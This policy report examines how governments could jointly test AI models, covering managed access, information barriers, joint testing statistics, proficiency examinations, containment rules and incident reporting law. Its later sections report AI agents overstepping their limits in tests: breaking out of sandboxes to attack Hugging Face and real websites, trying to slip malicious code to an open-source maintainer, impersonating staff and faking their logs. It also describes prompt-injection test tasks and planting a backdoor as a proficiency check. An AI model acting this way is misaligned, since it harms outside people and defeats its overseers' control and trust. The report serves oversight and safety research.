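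The reason is less certain. Early coverage treated the decision as Anthropic's own. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit the model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment and the White House didn't respond, Stan reported. The account therefore rests mainly on anonymous officials, but it is plausible because the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models in June.

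The American official also said that Washington had followed this policy with every new frontier model. But the Cabinet Office told IT Pro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both statements could be true if American testers had finished with Astra before AISI received it. In that case Washington was asking to test models first, a much smaller demand than a ban.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos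 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan said only that Britain had been working with Washington "to retain access", according to NDTV Profit. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If the American official described the motive correctly, Washington mostly wanted time to fix its own systems before anyone abroad could study what the model could attack. Even a test that leaked nothing about the model's design wouldn't remove this concern, but an agreed head start might. For instance, American testers could have a new model for 30 days before British testers received it. China would find this harder to accept, since it would fear that Washington might use the model against Chinese systems during those 30 days.

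### Covering the machine, hiding the measurement

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to allow inspections while protecting trade secrets. The treaty, in force since 1997, lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another. Its rules on managed access let the host put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers unrelated to the inspection. The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present, or let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to chemical weapons. Britain practised such inspections at its own sites before the treaty was finished. But by the mid-2020s no member had demanded a short-notice inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work between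 governments that suspected each other of cheating.

An AI developer could use similar rules to hide its training data and code while opening its test records to visitors. Suppose it has 200 records and visitors pick 20 at random to read. If the developer had doctored 20 of the 200, the visitors would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one doctored record. They might not recognise it as doctored, but the developer couldn't know in advance which records to make convincing.

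Managed access is harder to apply to the model itself. At a chemical plant, a secret process may sit in a different building from the equipment inspectors want to see. But a model's ability to find security flaws in a hospital's software may be the same ability that customers pay for, and the developer can't hide part of the model while inspectors test the rest. The method is better suited to inspecting a laboratory's security and its test environments.

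Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty with warheads. They can measure radiation to check that a container holds a real warhead, but the measurement could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier solves this by keeping the measurement inside a closed instrument, which compares it with values agreed beforehand and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. The host needs to know that the instrument reveals nothing else, and the inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. The two sides can build several identical instruments, choose one at random to use and let the inspector take another apart.

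The AI equivalent would be a closed computer that ran a model on agreed tasks and reported only whether the model had reached an agreed score. Bucknall and colleagues note early evidence that secure test environments can also keep the test data private. The number of questions has to be limited, because visitors who could keep changing the pass mark could find any whole-number score from 0 to 100 with seven yes-or-no answers, which can distinguish 128 possibilities.

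Even a single answer can be sensitive. If the light shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, the rival learns that the other country has a powerful weapon. An information barrier can hide how the model did it, but not the result, because the two governments met to obtain it. A single answer also doesn't help much in fixing faults, so the developer needs a full record of the failures even if the visitors see only the light.

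### A test for two governments that don't trust each other

Suppose that the United States and China want to know whether AI agents respect the limits people set for them. This is a good subject for a first test, because both governments worry about agents getting into systems where they don't belong, and the tasks needn't involve weapons or real networks. The test could work as follows:

1. Each government nominates an open-weight model from its own country. Both download the two models and calculate a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
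2. Each side writes 100 ordinary office tasks, such as paying invoices, for a simulated company. One server in the simulation is unlocked but off limits. Either side can strike out a task it considers unfair. They agree on the software, the number of attempts and the pass mark, say entering the server in fewer than 1% of attempts. They then make a fingerprint of the tasks and rules so that nobody can change them later.
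3. A neutral facility in Geneva buys several identical computers. The delegations choose one at random for the test, and each takes another home to dismantle. The test room has no network connection, and phones stay outside.
4. Both delegations check the fingerprints. They draw 100 of the tasks at random, and the computer runs each one 20 times with each model, making 2,000 attempts per model.
5. One sheet of paper leaves the room. It lists the fingerprints, the date and a pass or fail for each model. Both delegations sign it and then watch the facility's staff destroy the computer's drives.
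6. Each government runs the same tasks at home, where it can read everything the models did, and compares its results with the sheet.

Models that anyone can download are useful for a rehearsal because they don't need to be kept secret. Each government can check for itself whether the closed computer gave the right answer. If it didn't, the delegations could fix the procedure without having exposed anything valuable. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they tried out their instruments at each other's nuclear test sites.

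Some of the rules would have to change for an unreleased model. The developer would bring the model on its own guarded machine, which both sides would need to inspect before testing. The weights would be encrypted whenever the machine wasn't running, and visitors would never have direct access to them. The developer would also have to register the model's fingerprint before seeing the tasks, or it could train the model to pass them. The developer would receive the full record of any failures, while the visitors could read a few random examples in the room but not copy them.

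The easiest way to cheat would be to submit the wrong model. A company could register a less dangerous version than the one it uses for its real work, and the fingerprint would show only that nobody altered the file between registration and testing. Visitors could check a released model by comparing it with the public service on harmless tasks, but an unreleased model has no public service to compare it with.

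The exit rule can keep recordings in the room, but people also remember what they see, and an engineer may still go home with an idea for getting better performance from a model. To reduce this risk, the delegations could use only published techniques, but they would then probably underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

The hardware might cause as much trouble as the model. A large frontier model needs advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Chinese engineers could dismantle a spare computer and still miss a flaw hidden inside a chip. Governments could test smaller models on older chips, which are easier to obtain from several suppliers, but those models matter less.

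The delegations also need to decide before the test who may publish the results. If the Chinese model passed and the American one failed, Washington might refuse to sign the sheet, or Beijing might use the result in an advertising campaign. A rule that both results stay confidential for 60 days would give the failed model's developer time to fix it, but it wouldn't compel either government to bring its best model to Geneva.

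## Can every participant rely on the results of a joint test?

A joint test that leaks nothing is still of little use if one of the governments doubts the result. The International Network has tried joint testing three times, mainly to work out good methods.

### Three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |
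| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Six, all anonymised |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public question sets | 6,000 translated prompts, plus cybersecurity tasks | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| How they judged answers | Answer keys | AI graders and human reviewers | AI graders and human reviewers |

The 2024 pilot is the best evidence on whether separate teams get the same answer, because American, British and Singaporean testers each ran the same model themselves. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The American team got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. All three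 teams then exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on the text's length. After these faults were fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The teams couldn't debug the gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 73.3 in the British team's. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other teams kept theirs basic. None of these scores is wrong. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, while a government worried about a determined attacker would want the American one.

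For the second exercise, members translated or checked questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). After trial runs in three languages gave consistent totals, Singapore ran each question once in each language. An AI model graded the answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the grades looked fairly similar across languages until native speakers reviewed them and found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

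British testers also ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking exercises in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and used the same software, which saved them much of the debugging. American staff contributed to the analysis, even though Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not list the United States as a participant.

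The third exercise was the largest and the first devoted to AI agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they mainly wanted to understand the problems of testing agents rather than measure what the models could do. The figures below are therefore better evidence about testing than about the models.

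*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few tasks were ambiguous. For example, an agent asked to email someone might find two people with the same name, and the safe response was to ask which one. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they couldn't send any real money.

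Singapore ran every task once for each model in each language. Two other AI models and people who spoke the language judged the full record of what the agent had done. According to the human judges, Model A, a large closed model, behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary chat questions, reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the models and subjects were different, but they think the drop may show that agents are harder to make safe.

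Model A's 54% failure rate includes both harmful behavior and harmless tasks that the agent failed because it couldn't work its tools. In English, such tool-use failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Britain led the cybersecurity work. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists its own AI Office and the British and Australian institutes as the three bodies that ran the tests. They tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark. Each model normally got ten attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see its effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did much worse on Cybench.

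The Network doesn't appear to have run a fourth exercise in 2026. Its members have been writing guidance instead. NIST (2026) reports that members reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests in December 2025, when the US institute hosted them in San Diego. They completed their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul the following July. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, get a model's best performance and log what happened, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is useful, but only another exercise would show whether institutes that follow it now get the same results.

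### Why competent teams get different results

A tester has to choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it worsened the performance of one of the two cybersecurity models and barely affected the other. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the affected model in their detailed results, but Model F in their key findings. The detailed version is more likely to be right, because it includes an explanation of why F was less sensitive (its other settings already limited how varied its answers could be). The Korean team ran Model A on the leak and fraud tasks five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant difference. A rule that everyone must use the same temperature could therefore favour one model over another. It would be fairer to agree on how to choose the best setting for each model before the real test.

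The token budget can also mislead testers. Doubling Model E's allowance to five million tokens on Cybench produced almost no extra successes, even though it had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Model F often gave up early. Two teams that saw only the failures might draw opposite conclusions about how much time an agent needs, and only an experiment with several budgets would settle the question.

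The meaning of a score depends on how many attempts the model gets. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. If a model has a 30% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). One institute could therefore correctly report that the model usually fails, based on single attempts, while another correctly reports that it nearly always succeeds within ten. For an attack that can easily be repeated, the chance of succeeding at least once is more relevant.

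Removing a single tool made no significant difference in the third exercise, but faults in the simulated computers might have. The models ran into these faults, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues think a more capable model would probably have worked around them. If two institutes build the same task separately and one forgets a file, they are running different tests.

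Translation adds more variation, especially for agents, because testers have to decide how much of the program code to translate. If they change a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail. They also have to adapt the content. Because a Hindi speaker would be unlikely to use the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa, Singapore's testers replaced it with an Indian one for Hindi.

A safer score in another language can also be misleading. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results saw many more tool failures, and suspected that the model was too weak in Farsi to follow the hidden instructions. They expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. A tester who couldn't read Farsi might have reported that the model was safer in that language.

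The two AI judges also disagreed with the human verdicts, one in about 23% of cases across languages and the other in about 28%. In most languages the AI judges were too lenient. For instance, both rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Errors like these also shift the overall score. If humans pass 46 of 100 cases, and an AI judge wrongly passes 18 of the rest and wrongly fails five, it will report a pass rate of 59%.

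Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. Reviewers had to decide whether an agent could send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and in unclear cases some chose "not applicable" while others forced a pass or fail. Settling such cases before anyone sees the results would help, since a government might otherwise favour the reading that makes its own country's model look better.

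A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, so teams can get different results depending on how convincing their simulations are.

The teams in the 2024 exercise found their faults by reading one another's code and logs, which rival governments would restrict to protect an unreleased model. According to UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as datasets on weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. That is a reasonable limit between allies. Rivals could debug the procedure in a rehearsal on open-weight models, then use it unchanged on a secret one.

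### When a gap is only chance

Two institutes can follow the same procedure and still get different scores. For example, if each tests a model on its own 50 tasks, drawn at random from the same large pool, the model might succeed on 30 tasks (60%) at one institute and 22 (44%) at the other, a gap of 16 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain this, start by assuming that the model's true success rate is the same in both places. The best estimate of that rate is the combined one, 52 successes in 100 tasks, or p = 0.52. With n tasks at each institute, the standard error, roughly the typical size of a gap produced by chance, is

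√(p × (1 − p) × 2/n)

For 50 tasks each, the standard error of the gap is √(0.52 × 0.48 × 2/50), or about 10 percentage points. By the usual 5% convention, a gap is significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. That requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, which here is 19.6 points. The observed gap of 16 points is not significant, because chance alone would produce one at least as large about 11% of the time.

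If each institute instead ran 200 tasks with the same success rates, 120 successes against 88, the standard error would halve to five points and the threshold would drop to 9.8 points. The 16-point gap would then be well above the threshold. Two institutes with identical methods would see a gap that large only about once in 700 comparisons. At these success rates, the gap starts to exceed the threshold at about 75 tasks each.

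A gap that chance could explain doesn't prove that the institutes agree. With 50 tasks each, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 35 points in favour of the first institute to three points in favour of the second. Participants should therefore decide beforehand how large a disagreement would matter to them and use enough tasks to detect it. Running the original 50 tasks four times each wouldn't replace running 200 different ones, because repetition can't correct a sample that happens to include too many easy tasks.

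An easier option is for both institutes to use the same 50 tasks and compare the results task by task. The model might succeed on eight tasks at one institute and fail those eight at the other, with no differences in the opposite direction. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all eight would point the same way only once in 128 times. The totals would still be 30 and 22, but the gap would now be statistically significant.

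This makes the published averages from the third exercise look less reliable. Model A passed 57.1% of its tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, the simple formula gives a threshold of about 11 points, so a gap of almost ten could be chance. The tasks were translations of one another, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether the difference is real. By contrast, the GSM8K gap in the 2024 pilot was more than six points, while the American team put its own margin of error at half a point, so the teams were right to look for a bug.

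### Examining the testers

Statistics can show that two institutes disagree, but not which one made the mistake. Chemists deal with this by testing the laboratories. For example, the OPCW, the international chemical weapons inspectorate, requires the national laboratories that analyse its samples to take regular proficiency tests.

In each examination, the laboratories receive samples without being told what they contain. They have to identify any chemicals relevant to the treaty, out of an almost unlimited number of possibilities, and write a report. They also have to analyse blanks, which contain no planted chemical, to show whether they report chemicals that aren't there. OPCW (2025) lists separate written procedures for organising the tests, preparing the samples, evaluating the results and reporting them.

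The rules in OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) require a laboratory to hold a recognised accreditation, to have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and normally to take one every calendar year. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B, where A is the highest grade. According to a presentation hosted by AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency, this means a laboratory can miss only one planted chemical in three consecutive tests.

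If a laboratory falls short, the OPCW may suspend its status temporarily or withdraw it. The laboratory then gets no more real samples until it regains its status, although it can do some other work for the OPCW. The rule for biomedical samples, such as blood, seems stricter. Craig Brinkworth, who leads an Australian verification team, said that a laboratory must pass two annual tests in a row and loses its status if it fails any later one, according to Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*.

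The OPCW does use this power. In March 2026, four of its 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, which were spread across 24 countries, were under suspension. Only four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or D among their recent grades, so powerful allies don't seem to protect a laboratory from a bad result. The United States, China and Russia each had two laboratories in good standing, and Iran had one.

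Laboratories from rival countries even grade one another's work. In one round of chemical weapons proficiency tests, a Chinese military medical laboratory evaluated the reports of 22 laboratories, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The Chinese laboratory gave 19 As, two Bs and a C, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. Livermore has graded other rounds and received an A for that work. This precedent is more encouraging for Washington and Beijing than anything the AI institutes have done so far, because each side accepted the other's judgement of its technical skill.

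An AI version would need samples with known contents. An organiser could take an open-weight model and plant a harmless fault in it, for example by training it to reveal a fake password whenever a user mentions a particular invoice. Each institute would receive several numbered copies, some with the fault and some without, and have two weeks to identify the faulty ones. Institutes would lose marks for missing a fault or reporting one in a clean copy.

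Many AI tests produce a rate rather than a yes or no, so the examination would need to cover rates too. The organiser could measure a model's success rate over thousands of tasks, say 40%, and keep it secret. An institute that tested the model on 200 of those tasks, drawn at random, should get a result within about seven percentage points of the secret rate 95% of the time. The organiser could also slip in a few impossible tasks to see whether the institute notices or just records that the model failed.

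The organiser would have to make new samples for every round, since institutes would soon learn to spot the old faults. One country could prepare the samples and another mark the results, with the roles changing each year. An institute that failed could stay in the Network and keep contributing translations, but other countries would stop accepting its test reports until it passed again. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes an easier entry test and a scheme that pairs new laboratories with experienced ones. Both would suit countries that are still building an institute.

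An institute that passed would have shown that it was competent, but it could still miss faults. Whoever prepares a chemical test sample knows what went into it, whereas nobody has a complete list of the faults in a frontier model, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In real cases, the OPCW partly guards against missed findings by sending samples to at least two designated laboratories. Two AI institutes from rival countries could similarly test the same model separately. If both had passed the examination and their results agreed, either government would find it hard to dismiss them.

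### When a test does the damage

Even a competent institute can run a dangerous test. On 28 July 2026, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. The institute had set agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

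In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically asked to. The institute has found no evidence of resulting harm, but admits that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance.

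The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do at their best. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a setup mistake also made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. But agents misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs too, so better instructions would have reduced the problem without removing it.

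Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs weren't independent, so these figures aren't reliable failure rates for ranking the models. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The statistical method above assumes that one run can't influence the next, so poor containment can spoil a test's results as well as endanger outsiders.

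Private testers have had similar trouble. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a company name its engineers invented for a simulated target matched a real internet domain. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website during an Irregular test that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI said the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outside systems during tests.

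The problem continued after these incidents. The research organisation Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated staff, during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents got no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The evaluation was about alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend, so hacking tests aren't the only ones that need precautions.

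### Rules for a joint exercise

An accident in a national test embarrasses one institute. In a joint test between rivals, it could look like an attack by one participant on another, or by both on a third country. The participants would need to agree on at least these containment rules before they start:

- The host keeps the test environment off the internet and loads any software the agents need in advance. If a task can't work without a connection, the participants approve a short list of addresses and block everything else.
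- Staff from each delegation watch the runs as they happen, and any delegation can stop them. The British institute shut down its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun their unsanctioned activity three days earlier.
- The logs go to a separate machine, where agents can't falsify them as they did in the Hugging Face breach.
- Every run starts from a clean copy of the environment, with no way to leave messages for the next one.
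- Somebody who didn't write the task solves it by the intended route first, and checks that every invented name and address is really unused. Internet domains ending in ".test" or ".example" are safe choices because nobody can register them.
- The agents' instructions state what is off limits, but the barriers have to hold even if an agent ignores them.

The British institute has adopted several of these measures. It will require testers to justify internet access, watch evaluations live and check that tasks are solvable. It also plans to have METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. A joint exercise should name its outside reviewer before it starts, since two governments in a dispute might not agree on one.

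Consent is harder to arrange than containment because the people at risk may not know that a test is taking place. The developer can agree to switch off its model's safeguards, and a hospital can agree in writing to let agents attack a copy of its network, but neither can agree on behalf of a volunteer who maintains open-source software in another country. A government shouldn't be able to offer its citizens' websites as targets either. The agents must have no way to reach a real system unless its owner has given permission in advance.

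The agreement also has to cover what happens when something gets out anyway. The host should stop the test, warn the affected owner directly and tell every participating government within hours, even if it doesn't yet know which model was responsible. The testers can't count on victims to report the problem. The host should pay for the clean-up and settle the bill with the developer later. Otherwise, the owner of a small website could have to seek the cost from two foreign governments and an AI company.

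Strict containment will lower some scores. An agent without internet access can't look up a newly published software flaw, but a real attacker's agent could. Participants therefore have to use the same restrictions and record them next to the result, as they would the sampling temperature or the number of attempts. If a model fails to break into a network offline, testers should report that it failed offline, not that it can't break into networks.

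## Will incidents be reported, and will reports lead to fixes?

Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of an accident in its own testing about a week after noticing it. AI companies have often been slower. They disclosed a series of breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

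Nobody knows how many more incidents there have been. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. The executive's own tally, from company reports and other documented cases, is probably over 80, and about half of those reached somebody outside the company involved. Mitiga sells help with such incidents, so it has some interest in a high number.

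### Three kinds of record

The best-known public collections rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database was created because companies kept repeating mistakes for lack of a shared record of AI failures. By 2025 it held more than 1,000 incidents. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan the news and group articles into events, and has counted thousands. The two totals aren't comparable, because the OECD also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Neither total measures how often AI fails, since a rise may only mean that more journalists are covering the subject. These collections capture deepfake scams and wrongful arrests much better than laboratory accidents.

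In a confidential system, people instead tell a trusted body what went wrong, and it removes the names and passes on the lesson. This can bring in near misses that no journalist would hear about, but outsiders can't easily check the reports. Several large developers already have an agreement of this kind through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which found the details of its use unclear. It is therefore hard to tell how much the companies are learning from one another.

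Mandatory reports to a regulator can reveal incidents that a company would rather keep quiet, but only those above a legal threshold. Companies may also write them mainly to satisfy the law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* says participants at a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025 warned that purely mandatory systems produce poor reports and purely voluntary ones miss serious harm. In 2024, CSET had already argued for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting.

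### One incident on the OECD's form

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 fields in eight groups. A regulator, a company or a newspaper reader could fill in most of them. The table shows how a record of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face might look. Most of the entries come from *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) and an article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

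| Group of fields | What the reporter enters | Entry for Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date, place, sources | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; 11–13 July 2026; United States; statements by both companies |
| Harm details | Severity, type and size of harm | Actual harm: intrusion into a company's systems; limited financial loss, no physical injury |
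| People and planet | Who was affected, and which OECD AI principles are at stake | Hugging Face and its staff; security and safety, accountability |
| Economic context | Industry and setting | Software; an internal test by the developer |
| Data and input | Data the system learned from or received | Tasks from a hacking benchmark; training data not public |
| AI model | Type of model and its configuration | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with filters against cyberattacks switched off |
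| Task and output | The job, the degree of autonomy, the result | Solve hacking tasks in a closed environment; no human ordered the attack; agents went after the answers |
| Other information | Anything else that helps | Irregular activity at OpenAI since May |

With a few hundred records like this, an official in Nairobi could look up every case where a developer switched off its filters for a test. But even simple entries can be uncertain. Arnold and Llerena describe agents built on two models, while KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three.

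The form also lacks the detail an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. Arnold and Llerena list what people still needed to know in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how much effort it took to regain control. Answering those questions requires an investigation.

### Who told whom about Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report, and announced this the next day. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers.

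At the end of August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. The public therefore learned a lot about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

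A prompt report of the May activity might have prevented the July attack. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another May incident, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI had told other companies about it within days, Hugging Face would have known that the danger was real and had about two months to prepare for agents that attack outside systems, though it might still have been unprepared.

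### California's threshold

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold".

The law has four categories of incident, which A&O Shearman summarises as harmful access to model weights, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control, and deceptive behaviour that increases catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the first three require actual harm. For one of them, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The state would probably learn of an incident that large without a report.

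An incident falls into the deception category only if the model (1) deceived its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, (2) did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and (3) did so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the first condition was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second was arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking skills, and the third looked hardest to satisfy.

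By the end of August, outside investigators had reported that the agents faked parts of their logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. But Snow had given his answer more than two weeks earlier. The law's basic fault is that a company has to report an incident only once it knows what the incident means, and often only an investigation can establish that.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition into laws that take effect at the beginning of 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition, and no breakout so far has clearly met it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

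About every three months, large developers must also send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so these summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports.

After the breach, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This change would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. It wouldn't have covered a later incident in which an Anthropic model filled in real visa applications on a US government website, because the form was public and the model stole nothing.

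### Europe's duty

The AI Act sets a lower threshold for which incidents must be reported, though it is still unclear. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Reports must reach the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

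OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, though it may not have been required to, because nobody died and no power station failed. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. They also report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

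That makes Europe the only place where a report under an AI law is known to have led a regulator to ask for more information. The AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Office can now demand documents and fine a company for incomplete answers. To encourage candour, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

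Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, have a separate duty to notify national authorities of serious incidents that arise from use of the systems (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

### Washington's demand

The visa applications prompted the American government to act. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 19 applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. The model was meant to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, it found the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

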